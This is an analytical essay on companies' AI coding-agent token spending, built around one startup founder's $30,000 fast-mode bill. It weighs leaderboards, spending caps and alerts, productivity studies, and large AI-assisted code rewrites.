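Scott Wu runs Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Rogelberg's *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (2026), he calls tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but thinks companies that rank engineers by tokens should rank them by output instead. He doesn't object to large bills, and says the cost is "very clearly worth it" if engineers ship three times as much. Cognition earns money when companies use agents, so his criticism of the rankings is more credible than his defence of the spending.

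The best-known ranking was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard of the 250 heaviest token users among more than 85,000 staff. Orosz reports in *The Pulse*, a column in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Engineers at Meta said the people at the top were producing throwaway work. Meta took the leaderboard down within two days of the first press report. Orosz estimates that the tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. His estimate is probably far too high. Steinberger's average was $2.16 per million even at fast-mode rates, and at that price Meta's tokens would have cost about $130 million.

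Staff at other companies also inflated their AI usage. A Microsoft engineer admitted asking the AI questions already answered in the documentation and having it prototype features that the engineer never meant to build. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, and some met it by having the tools build software unrelated to their jobs. Amazon also dropped a leaderboard, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

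In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares tokenmaxxing with counting lines of code. Software companies once used line counts to measure programmers' productivity, but later stopped. Programmers can pad their code, and a good fix may delete more lines than it adds. LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing is the new lines of code* suggests that managers repeated the mistake because token counts are easy to get, as most AI tools come with a usage dashboard.

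The comparison also shows a problem with Wu's alternative, since lines of code were themselves an attempt to measure output. Tan's claim of a 400-fold gain still relies on them. Many companies now count pull requests (proposed code changes) instead, but agents can inflate that number without anyone intending it. Pike found that the team's cloud agents pushed unfinished pull requests about ten times as often as sessions run by people. Measuring output therefore requires checking whether customers use the result, which takes longer than reading a dashboard.

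None of this explains Dhawan's bill, since a founder has no manager to impress. But it does mean the size of the bill isn't evidence of how much work he did. Fast mode makes the total even less informative, because leaving it on would have moved him up in a ranking by dollars spent.

George Sivulka, who founded Hebbia, an AI company with clients such as BlackRock and KKR, thinks critics of token counts miss the real fault, which is that hardly anyone can explain a task clearly enough for an agent to do it well. The amount spent "was never the real problem", he writes in an essay that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *‘You just hired a million bad employees’*. An agent with poor instructions keeps calling itself to correct its own mistakes, which Sivulka calls "spending tokens on spending tokens".

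A vague request that doubles the number of calls in a coding session can more than triple the cost, which supports his point. His estimates that 1 employee in 100 knows how to give an AI the context it needs, and that "80% of tokens today do nothing", are weaker evidence. The second figure only repeats the one in his claim that 80% of employees do nothing.

Lichtenberg pairs the essay with remarks AI companies made at an event held by the bank UBS. One unnamed company spent $20,000 on Anthropic's models in December and was about to pass $1 million in July, a 50-fold rise in seven months. The company said "we're not throttling back", but it had begun sending alerts when monthly spending crossed a threshold and planned to keep administrative staff off the most expensive models. UBS had estimated a month earlier that token costs were a real concern for about 60% of organisations, and it thought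 the share had since grown.

Lichtenberg treats these figures as support for Sivulka, but they show only that bills were rising and companies were worried, not how much of the money was wasted. The company with the 50-fold rise evidently thought it was getting something in return, but was adding controls anyway.

### Keeping the agents and cutting the bill

Marty Kausas of Pylon takes a similar position. He calls engineers' spending "clearly worth it", Business Insider reports, but in other roles he sees "apps nobody uses, skills someone already built". Pylon's support team already needs approval for more tokens. Kausas doesn't say how he measured the return in either group.

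Pylon's bill is a weak example of the need for individual spending limits. It rose from $400,000 to $1.4 million a year because the company passed 150 seats, so capping each person's use would not have prevented the increase, though staying below 150 seats might have. Kausas's accidental $4,000 in spending is a better example. Business Insider reported in its summary that this happened in one day, but Kausas wrote in his post that it took three. Even at the three-day rate, a month of spending would total $40,000, more than Dhawan's bill.

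In late April 2026, Orosz's *The Pulse* reported how 15 businesses were handling fast-rising token costs, based on accounts from their staff. About half had let spending rise and begun to measure the results. The others were moving people to cheaper models, capping spending or requiring approval above a limit. Most companies in the first group had briefly considered cuts but rejected them as premature, since nobody yet knew how much the best tools helped. A principal engineer at a startup of about 50 people feared that stopping the momentum would do more harm than the token costs.

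The closest match to Turbo AI in size was an AI infrastructure startup with about 15 people. Its monthly spending per developer had risen from about $200 to $3,000 in six months, and the growth wasn't slowing. Its seven developers together spent about $21,000 a month, less than Dhawan spent alone.

People in the survey disagreed sharply about spending like Dhawan's, which averaged $1,000 a day. The founder of an infrastructure company with about 700 staff was comfortable with $5,000 a month per employee, given what engineers cost, but said people who spend $1,000 a day on endless agent loops produce "junk that never ships". A manager at a healthcare company was pleased that one engineer had spent $1,400 on a single day's session, and wanted the team to spend more. Both spoke anonymously and from impression, but the manager could cite a result, since the same team was coping with traffic that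 was growing more than tenfold a year.

By June, limits were common in larger companies. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were all capping employees' use. Most of the more than 50 companies that the research firm SemiAnalysis talked to had a hard cap, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month per employee, according to *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026). The two samples are too different to show that companies changed their minds after April, though *The Pulse* (Orosz, 2026) reported in late May that engineering leaders were holding spending back.

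Huang and colleagues blame the overruns at Meta and Uber on poor incentives and lax oversight, and think there was plenty of worthwhile work to spend the tokens on. They also expect AI budgets to keep growing. If they are right, companies that adopt the limits are steering their spending and still have confidence in agents.

Pike's startup provides the most useful evidence for a company like Turbo AI because it cut a comparable bill. It had been spending $10,000 a week, or about $43,000 a month. Within a couple of days, the team brought spending "way down" while keeping most of its speed. Pike doesn't give the new total, but the result suggests that the last few thousand dollars a week had added very little.

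Pike recommends saving money partly by using cheaper models. Cursor's Composer model cost $0.50 per million tokens, a twentieth of Claude Fable's price. Choosing the right model for each task is harder than it sounds, because a task that looks easy can turn out to be very difficult. A small model may then spend a long time writing code that doesn't work.

Other savings come from using fewer tokens. Pike's agents ran tests in a mode that printed every detail, then read all of it, when the word "success" would have been enough. Each unfinished pull request set off automated tests and further AI checks, so the team had agents send them less often. Pike also advises leaving agents idle while the team thinks or talks to customers, because working fast in the wrong direction is also expensive. Pike notes that Composer's fast version cost $3 per million tokens, six times the standard rate, and that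 agents working in the cloud often don't need the extra speed.

### What each control would have done

Most of these measures would have reduced Dhawan's bill only indirectly, since his known problem was a setting left on. The table estimates the month's bill under each type of control, at the lowest and highest fast-mode multiples that applied in mid-2026. It assumes that he was spending a steady $1,000 a day, all of it in fast mode, and would have turned the setting off as soon as a control alerted him to it.

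| Control | Bill if fast mode doubled the price | Bill if it multiplied the price by six |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Personal total, checked after one day | $15,500 | about $5,800 |
| Alert at $3,000 | $16,500 | $7,500 |
| Cap at $1,500, raised once he finds the cause | $15,750 | $6,250 |
| Default model 30% cheaper, fast mode still on | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Fast mode off from the start | $15,000 | $5,000 |

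The exact threshold matters little here, as long as somebody finds the setting in the first week and not at the end of the month. An alert on the third day costs only $1,000 to $1,700 more than a check on the first.

**Visible personal totals** are the cheapest control, but also the easiest to ignore. Kausas says they come first, because people "see their personal number and they're shocked". A daily total of $1,000 would surprise most people who believed they were paying standard rates. But a founder who has never worked at standard speed has nothing to compare that total with, and it doesn't show which setting caused the spending. Displaying totals can also encourage spending, as it did at Salesforce when the display came with a minimum.

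**Alerts** reach people who don't check their spending. At a cybersecurity company in the SemiAnalysis talks, the monthly guideline is $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. When someone goes over, a manager gets an alert and talks to them, and the work continues. Dhawan would have passed the $4,000 guideline on the fourth or fifth day. But alerts fail when nobody acts on them, as happened with the overage emails at Pike's startup. An alert sent only to the person spending the money may not achieve much during a busy week.

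Hard caps limit spending even when nobody is monitoring it. Uber set its limit at $1,500 a month and considers requests for more case by case. Dhawan would have reached that limit on the second day. He would then have had a strong reason to find out where the money had gone, though he could also have raised the cap without checking. But not every limit is a hard cap. Salesforce engineers could exceed their monthly "maximum" of $250 for Claude Code by pressing a button. Anderson (2026), in *AI spending needs visibility, ownership, and controls*, sensibly advises companies to check what a tool enforces.

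Shopify uses a circuit breaker that cuts off a person's access when their spending jumps within a day. The employee can restore access if the jump was deliberate. The company has found runaway agents and bugs in its own systems this way. The circuit breaker might have missed Dhawan's problem, because if fast mode was on from the first day, his spending would have been high but steady. If he turned it on partway through the month, the jump would have been easier to detect.

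Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also looks at which developers spend the most per token, and has found that they tend to be doing in-depth work. Fast mode would make that measure less reliable, because it raises the cost per token of routine work too.

**Cheaper default models** can reduce spending when staff don't think about which model a task needs. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain says many companies let staff use Claude Opus for everything, including emails. One software company of about 2,000 people in Orosz's survey cut its costs by 30% by changing the default. Another, with more than 10,000 people, starts its coding tool on the cheaper Claude Sonnet every time, so anyone who prefers Opus has to choose it again. An e-commerce company instead forbids anything below Opus 4.7 for coding, because one small error in the live product can create hours of work.

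A cheaper default model might not have lowered Dhawan's bill, because turning on fast mode in Claude Code could switch a session to an Opus model. Even if it had, it would not have revealed the mistake. Requiring users to choose a speed at startup would be more useful.

**Approval for fast mode** addresses the cause directly. In mid-2026, according to Anthropic's manual, administrators on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans could make every session start with fast mode off, and a single line of configuration disabled it entirely. One aerospace manufacturer in the SemiAnalysis talks had turned it off for everyone as unnecessary. If Dhawan was using Claude Code under a company plan, Turbo AI could have done the same at no cost. Starting each session at standard speed would not help if someone turned fast mode on in a session that then ran unattended for days. But someone working at a keyboard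 would have to choose fast mode again each session, so they couldn't leave it on by forgetting about it.

### A balance that refills itself

Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was out to dinner when he checked his usage dashboard and found that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000, according to *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Although his account's prepaid balance looked like a limit, the system charged his card another $1,000 every time the balance ran out.

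A prepaid balance caps spending because work stops when the money runs out, but automatic top-up removes that cap. The $1,000 in Jenkins's settings fixed the size of each refill but didn't limit the number of refills. One refill a day for 30 days would come to $30,000. Dhawan could have run up his bill this way, since Claude Code subscribers pay for fast mode with usage credits, but there is no report of how he paid. A monthly limit on refills would restore the cap while keeping the convenience of automatic top-up.

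Many of Jenkins's employees have limits and need approval to exceed them, but he doesn't. Dhawan was probably in a similar position. Requiring a manager's approval for large requests doesn't restrain a founder, who has no manager, so a founder has to set a limit in advance or give someone else the authority to question their spending.

Jenkins responded by using cheaper models for simple tasks and a tool that makes the AI answer in short, blunt sentences. He estimates that the tool cuts token use by 70%. The saving on a coding bill would be smaller, because most of the cost comes from rereading old text. In the sample session, cutting the model's writing by 70% lowers the cost by 23%, from $8.45 to about $6.50. Jenkins doesn't think the waste is a reason to cut back on AI, since Maxio's revenue now grows without headcount rising as fast as it used to.

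### The $81,267 game

Slash, a San Francisco company that provides business banking and corporate cards, published a false story about an accidental AI bill that paid off. In June 2026 it posted on X that an employee had spent $80,000 on a meme-themed shooting game after the company encouraged staff to write more software with AI. Chowdhury (2026), in *Slash employee accidentally burns $81,000 in AI credits*, reported that the employee, Nicolas Brillante, shared what looked like a usage dashboard showing $81,267 and called the spending "a genuine accident". The game attracted players and press coverage around the world.

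Dave Anderson is the marketing chief of PointFive, which sells software for controlling AI costs. In *The $81,267 week* (2026), he wrote that the money "might genuinely have been worth it", but that nobody could tell until the invoice arrived. In September PointFive withdrew an AI-spending anecdote from an article by Anderson, with a note that nobody had established its original source or how the amount was billed. The note doesn't name the company, but the earlier article makes clear that the anecdote was this one.

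Slash has since gone further than PointFive, writing in *The Tokenmaxxing Epidemic* that "none of it was real" and that Brillante spent less than $200 on the game. Slash sells cards and alerts for controlling expenses and advertises them in the same article, so both versions of the story served its marketing. The second version is much easier to believe. At $8.45 a session, $200 buys about 24 coding sessions, a reasonable number for a simple game. The original sum would buy about 9,600, or about one a minute, day and night, for a week.

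Other examples in this debate have similar problems. Lichtenberg says Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month, but Futurism traces that figure to a consultant talking about an unnamed company.

International Business Times UK reported the false story as fact on 26 June, under the headline *Developer Accidentally Burned $81,000 in AI Tokens While Building a Meme Game*, 17 days before it published its report on Turbo AI. Both stories have a young company, a huge accidental bill and a cheerful comment from the person responsible. Because the outlet didn't catch the first story, its report is weaker evidence for Dhawan's bill. The similarities don't make his claim false, and no one at Turbo AI has withdrawn it.

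Slash spends over $200,000 a month on AI, according to its head of product, Andy Jiang, in The FR's *How one fintech made AI part of every employee’s job*. The company sets no hard cap, but its in-house agent shows the cost of each session next to the messages, and a dashboard in the office displays every employee's total. Jiang says Slash is profitable and would impose limits if hiring people became the more productive choice.

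### What a cap might stop

Supporters of heavy spending reply that a strict cap prevents unexpected successes as well as unexpected costs, because nobody can predict which experiment will become a product. Caps also most restrict the people who use agents most. At the aerospace manufacturer, some heavy users used up their $250 monthly allowance in four days. A finance company in Orosz's survey found that staff used up a $100 limit in three to five working days, and it was preparing to raise the limit much higher. SemiAnalysis sets no limits on its own staff because its top performers use the most tokens.

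A $200 cap would not have stopped Slash's game, so the reply has lost its best example. It is still a fair point against low, rigid limits. A founder who hits one at midnight, with agents halfway through a promising task, may lose a night of work because of a cap set months earlier.

An alert avoids that loss. At Dhawan's average rate, missing one during eight hours of sleep would cost about $330, a tolerable price for letting a good experiment run until morning. A runaway group of agents can spend far more overnight, so a company still needs a hard cap above the alert, set at a sum it couldn't comfortably lose. After the alert, the person in charge can look at the work and decide whether to continue before spending reaches the cap.

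The objection is even weaker against a limit on fast mode. An agent at standard speed uses the same model and can make the same discovery, only later. A developer who is waiting for the result can turn fast mode on with one command.

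## Does more token spending produce more useful work?

Dhawan's "it was worth it" could mean that the work was worth more than the whole bill, that getting it sooner was worth the fast-mode premium, or that the company had no better use for the money. One of these can be true even if another isn't.

| | Standard speed | Fast mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 more |
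| Value of the finished work | $45,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 more |
| Gain | $35,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 less |

A founder who runs this job in fast mode gains $20,000 and can truthfully call it worth it, but would have gained $35,000 at standard speed. The founder paid $20,000 extra for a result worth only $5,000 more, and the mistake won't show up in the accounts because the project made money. Standard speed can also be the wrong choice. If the company had only $10,000 to spend that month and would have gained $50,000 by spending it on advertising, it should have postponed the job.

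If all of Dhawan's work ran in fast mode, between $15,000 and $25,000 of the bill was a premium for speed, depending on the model. To justify that premium, the extra speed would have to be worth that much in a single month, regardless of how good the work was.

### Spending and finished work

The best evidence on whether more tokens produce more work comes from JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 of the company's engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. They matched the company's token records for every coding-agent call to each engineer's commits (saved changes to the code). They then compared each engineer's weeks with one another, so differences in role or skill between engineers don't distort the result.

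In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits (95% confidence interval of about 2% to 25%). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those near the high end of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those near the low end.

A 10% gain can still be a good deal, because tokens are cheap compared with engineers, at least at first. Suppose that an engineer who uses $100 of tokens a month does $15,000 of work, and that the JetBrains ratio holds at every level of spending.

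| Tokens per month | Value of the month's work | Added cost | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $15,000 | | |
| $1,000 | about $20,200 | $900 | about $5,200 |
| $10,000 | about $27,300 | $9,000 | about $7,100 |
| $30,000 | about $31,500 | $20,000 | about $4,200 |

Raising monthly token spending from $100 to $1,000 produces work worth almost six times the added cost, while raising it from $10,000 to $30,000 loses nearly $16,000. Beyond about $3,000 a month, each extra dollar of tokens produces less than a dollar of work. That threshold is very sensitive to the ratio, and at the top of the confidence interval it rises to just under $30,000. It also depends on how much the person's work is worth. At the central ratio, spending $30,000 makes sense for someone whose work would be worth about $110,000 a month with only $100 of tokens. That figure would be extraordinary for an engineer, but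 not absurd for the founder of a product that earns $1 million a month.

The table is based on the assumption that extra money buys extra tokens, which doesn't hold for fast mode. Fast mode costs twice the standard price, so $30,000 buys only as many tokens as $15,000 would at the standard price.

It also treats an association as cause and effect. The JetBrains engineers chose how much to use the agents, so a busy week could have raised both tokens and commits, which would make the true effect even smaller than 10%. But commits are a noisy measure of work. When the researchers corrected for that noise, they estimated that a doubling of commits went with about 40% more tokens, rather than about 20%, which is still far from double. A delay between using tokens and committing code doesn't explain the weak link either, since the two rose together on the same day and the link disappeared after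 about four working days.

Some of the missing output may be work that never becomes a commit. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two fifths of the tokens don't vary with the week's commits. An anonymous company survey suggests that some of these tokens go to tasks other than coding, such as analysing data, research or planning. Technical employees reported using the agent for such tasks that week in 89% of their evaluations of coding agents. Those who used it only for coding reported saving a median of 3 hours that week, compared with 10 hours for those with two or more other uses.

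The same survey also found signs of waste. When asked what made them lose time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or poor output. Across the company, 55% of those who answered said they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The token count doesn't distinguish a prototype that informs a design from one that somebody throws away, so the two fifths is an upper limit on waste by this measure, which excludes tokens spent on commits that nobody needed.

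Several of the researchers work at JetBrains, which builds AI coding tools, so they had no obvious reason to make token spending look unproductive. Unlike Turbo AI, however, JetBrains has large, established products, where earlier research found smaller gains from AI. A young company may have more easy improvements left to make.

### Other companies' figures

Agarwal and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a study by He and colleagues of a company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. Output rose 2.09-fold, but AI spending rose at least 20-fold, so the AI cost per pull request rose nearly tenfold. Whether that was a bad deal depends on how large the AI bill was at the start.

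Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that in the first quarter of 2026, the fifth of developers who spent the least on tokens spent about $3 each and merged 11 pull requests each. The fifth who spent the most spent $1,822 each and merged 23. Jellyfish emphasises that the token cost per merged pull request was $0.28 in the first group and $89.32 in the second. The heavy users merged 12 more pull requests for $1,819 more, or about $152 for each additional one, which is probably less than the cost of an engineer's time for a typical pull request. The main problem with the comparison is that the two groups are different people, and developers who already ship a lot may also use agents more.

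The top group's spending comes to about $600 a month, a fiftieth of Dhawan's, so these figures can't show what happens at $30,000. In a later report, Jellyfish (2026) writes that slightly higher spending produced slightly more code in 2025, but that this relationship "broke" in the first half of 2026, as teams moved to agents that run for long periods on their own. Jellyfish sells tools for tracking AI costs, so it benefits from that conclusion, though the JetBrains data suggest the same thing.

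Counts of pull requests also leave out the work of fixing them later. *Tokenmaxxing*, an article by Faros AI, another analytics vendor, reports that as AI use grew among 22,000 developers, they completed 34% more tasks, but bugs per developer rose 54% and the median review took five times as long. Entelligence AI (2026), which sells code-review tools, examined over a million pull requests and found that the number grew 2.6-fold while the number that teams later reversed grew 3.7-fold. The share reversed therefore rose by about 40%, but if it was small to start with, teams still kept most of the additional work.

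Both companies sell a remedy for the problems they describe, and neither result isolates the effect of token spending. Still, the results suggest that a founder who counts only what the agents delivered in the month of the bill will overestimate the value of that work, because many of the bugs turn up later.

More expensive models may not help as much as their test scores suggest. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracked developers' pull requests, including how many they merged within seven days, and found that developers did not get more done when they got a higher-scoring model. A startup that pays for the top model on every task should therefore check whether it finishes more work than it would with a cheaper one.

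### When an agent uses more tokens on a task

Tests of coding agents avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give an agent the same task repeatedly and check the answer automatically. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agents succeeded less often on the tasks where they used the most tokens. This could be because hard tasks take more work, but token use also varied up to 30-fold between runs on the same task, and accuracy peaked at a moderate number of tokens, according to the summary in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026).

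In earlier research cited by the same paper, failed attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average. The gap varied by agent in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs that needed changes in several places. Failed repairs took 32.5% more input tokens than successful ones with Codex and 440% more with Google's Gemini command-line tool.

If a failed attempt costs four times as much as a successful one, half the money goes to failures even when an agent succeeds four times out of five. A large bill can therefore be a sign that agents were stuck.

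An agent that can't find the bug keeps looking, so failure causes high token use at least as much as high token use causes failure. Giving an agent fewer tokens therefore won't necessarily make it more successful. But the findings do suggest setting an alert for when a run has used several times the normal amount for its kind of task.

How an agent uses its tokens matters more than how many it uses. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) compared agents on 119 coding tasks from scientific software. Claude Opus 5 solved 48% of them on the first try with a moderate number of tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took in more text and solved 42%. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that describing tasks carefully substantially reduced token use on some of them. This supports Sivulka's complaint about poorly explained work better than his own estimates do.

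Cutting tokens can also backfire. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* explains that when a tool gives an agent a shortened result, the agent may need extra calls to get the missing information.

### Measuring developers' speed

The evidence on whether AI makes developers faster has changed a good deal since 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial from February to June of that year and found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. People still quote this surprising result, but the tools in the trial are now well over a year out of date.

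METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal and probably understated the speed-up, since the people who benefit most from AI are the most likely to refuse to work without it. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) wrote that more recent models seemed to speed developers up materially, by more than the raw data showed.

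AI also seems to produce very large gains on some days. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when a person contributed, their changes would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce, by the models' estimates. These estimates were not based on timing engineers, and the OpenAI staff who build Codex are presumably among its most skilled users.

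These measurements support paying for coding agents, but they compare working with AI to working without it. They don't show how much more a developer gets done with $30,000 of tokens than with $3,000.

### Two rewrites with known costs

A token bill of this size can buy a great deal of software work. In 2026 GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot agents from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents existed. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in tokens. That is around $36,000 a month, slightly more than Dhawan spent.

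Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, estimates that it would once have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two" (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). If that team had five people who each cost $200,000 a year, the work would have cost $1 million to $2 million. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version runs at least three times as fast as the old one.

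The $120,000 doesn't include about three weeks of Toub's own time, according to Engineer's Codex (2026) in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls the popular "one engineer" version true only in a narrow sense, because teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. They had a lot to review because the port arrived in 128 pull requests while the team kept shipping releases, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

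The other project went much faster. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate its 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of cached input and 690 million of output, which would cost about $165,000 at API prices. That is $15,000 a day, 15 times Dhawan's rate. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

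Sumner took care not to waste the tokens. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote it and two others looked for faults. Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks, showed whether the new version behaved like the old one. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before broke. The team has fixed them all.

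In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) objects that the work didn't end after 11 days. By 27 July, Bun had not published a numbered release with the new code, and the project's bot had 2,475 open pull requests, up from 1,277 on 9 July. The $165,000 also seems to leave out the cost of the computers that ran the tests. Lockwood suggests that the total could be approaching $800,000, but this assumes the project still cost $10,000 a day. However, Claude Code had been running on the new code since 17 June. Willison (2026) notes that start-up became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed", which is what a team wants from a rewrite like this.

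Both accounts come from companies that sell AI tools. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner didn't have to pay for the tokens and had less reason to economise.

As with Fundable AI's headcount comparison, the company saves on human labour only if it would otherwise have paid for that labour. Sumner writes that the team "never would've done that" by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. The gain from Bun's rewrite is the value of a more stable Bun, minus the cost of the rewrite. The same problem affects a more extreme claim from the software company Asana, which used Codex to remove an outdated testing system for about $12,000 and compared this with a plan expected to cost roughly $6 million over at least five years. Orosz questions that estimate.

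Rewriting existing software also suits agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex explains, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, so a computer can check much of the result. A new product has no such reference, and nobody can write a test for whether students will like a new kind of flashcard. These cases make $30,000 look reasonable if Dhawan spent the month moving Turbo AI to a new codebase with good tests, but they are much weaker evidence about what he got for the money if his agents were inventing features.

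They don't justify fast mode either. Bun's port was quick because dozens of agents worked in parallel, which doesn't raise the price of a token.

### More code and faster progress

The leading AI companies use coding agents more heavily than almost anyone, and their reports seem to contradict each other. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). That month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

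Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's findings can both be true, because Anthropic measured code and Google DeepMind measured progress. Google DeepMind's internal index of what its models can do had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so human attention may have limited progress. It is hard to believe that an Anthropic engineer now does 45 times as much useful work as in 2024. An earlier internal study at Anthropic found a rise in merged pull requests per engineer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, similarly describes that rise as an increase in the volume of output, not in productivity in the strict sense.

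Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The effect may have grown quickly since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant a broader kind of help than the report covered. An index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but it can be slow to show a recent change.

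Turbo AI's equivalent of Google DeepMind's index would be the number of students who subscribe and stay subscribed. If agents greatly increase the amount of code but those numbers grow no faster than before, the company is not getting faster growth for its money.

### Why a founder's word isn't enough

Dhawan's verdict deserves some weight because he knows far more about his month than any outsider, but even an honest founder is badly placed to judge how useful his own spending was.

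The selection bias in founders' public accounts can be severe. Suppose 100 startups each spend $30,000 on tokens in a month and 20 of them get good value. If half of the satisfied founders post about it and only 1 in 20 of the others do, readers will see ten success stories and four regrets, even though 80 of the startups didn't get good value.

Founders also judge the spending after they see the results, so they can call a lucky experiment a wise purchase and still count a disappointing month as learning. In the JetBrains survey, 59% of technical employees who used the agents said the week's tasks had produced "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Some of that learning will pay off later, but if founders always count learning as a return, they can justify any bill.

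The hardest problem is that a founder who says a $30,000 month was worth it has to guess what a $3,000 month would have produced. In METR's 2025 trial, developers misjudged even tasks they had just finished, believing AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Pike's startup is one of the few that have seen the effect of spending less. It cut its spending sharply and kept most of its speed.

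### The records that would settle it

Turbo AI probably has most of the data needed to answer the question for Dhawan's bill. His provider's usage records should show the model, the number of tokens and the amount charged each day. If they also show the speed setting, the company can calculate in a few minutes exactly how much of the $30,000 was a premium over the standard-speed price.

To judge the whole bill, the company would need to link the agents' sessions to their results. The code history shows which changes went live and which were later reversed or rewritten. Product data show whether students used the new features a month or two later and whether more of them paid. A list of abandoned work is just as important, because failed attempts can use a large share of the tokens.

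Whether fast mode's premium was worth paying depends on how much waiting it saved. At the rate in WorkOS's test, about $90 per hour saved, a $15,000 premium would have saved roughly 165 hours, or more than five hours a day over a month. Session logs would show whether Dhawan used the saved time, by replying within a minute of an agent finishing, or left the result until morning.

It is harder to tell afterward whether the company had a better use for the money. It would help to know what else the founders were considering that month, such as another engineer or more advertising, and what the last $30,000 they spent on each had brought in.

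A small experiment would be more convincing than any of these records. Dhawan could toss a coin each morning for two months to decide whether to use fast mode that day, and record which tasks he finishes and what they cost. He'd need to count tasks by the day he started them, so that work left over from a slow day isn't credited to a fast one. Sixty days would be too few to detect a small difference, but a small difference wouldn't justify fast mode if it costs an extra $500 a day.

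## Can a startup afford bills of this size?

At $30,000 a month, Dhawan's spending would come to $360,000 a year. Turbo AI's annual recurring revenue was at least $10 million, so the spending would be at most 3.6% of that, though being able to afford it doesn't show that it was worthwhile.

The same bill could put a startup with no customers out of business. If the startup had $750,000, the amount Turbo AI raised, and spent it only on tokens, the money would last 25 months. With another $45,000 a month in costs, including the founders' living expenses, it would last 10 months, compared with nearly 17 without the tokens.

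However, one month's bill doesn't establish the yearly cost. Dhawan presumably turned fast mode off once he noticed it. If he had used it for all his work that month, the same work at standard speed would have cost $5,000 to $15,000. One month at $30,000 and eleven at the standard-speed cost would total $85,000 to $195,000, less than 2% of Turbo AI's revenue. But the yearly cost could exceed $360,000 if he left fast mode on and gave the agents more to do.

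Sacra describes Turbo AI as profitable at its current size but gives no margin. If the company keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, a bill of 3.6% of revenue equals 18% of that profit. Sacra puts the subscription price at around $20 a month, so covering $30,000 takes a month's payments from about 1,500 subscribers, before any of the costs of serving them.

### Compared with an engineer

A US software engineer earns roughly $16,000 a month, according to *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026). The article doesn't specify whether that includes payroll taxes and benefits. If it does, Dhawan's $30,000 bill would have paid for nearly two engineers for a month. If taxes and benefits add another 25%, which is an assumption, an engineer costs $20,000 a month and the bill would have paid for one and a half.

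At standard speed, his work would have cost less than one engineer. If he ran everything in fast mode, that added somewhere between $15,000 and $25,000, which is about the cost of another engineer.

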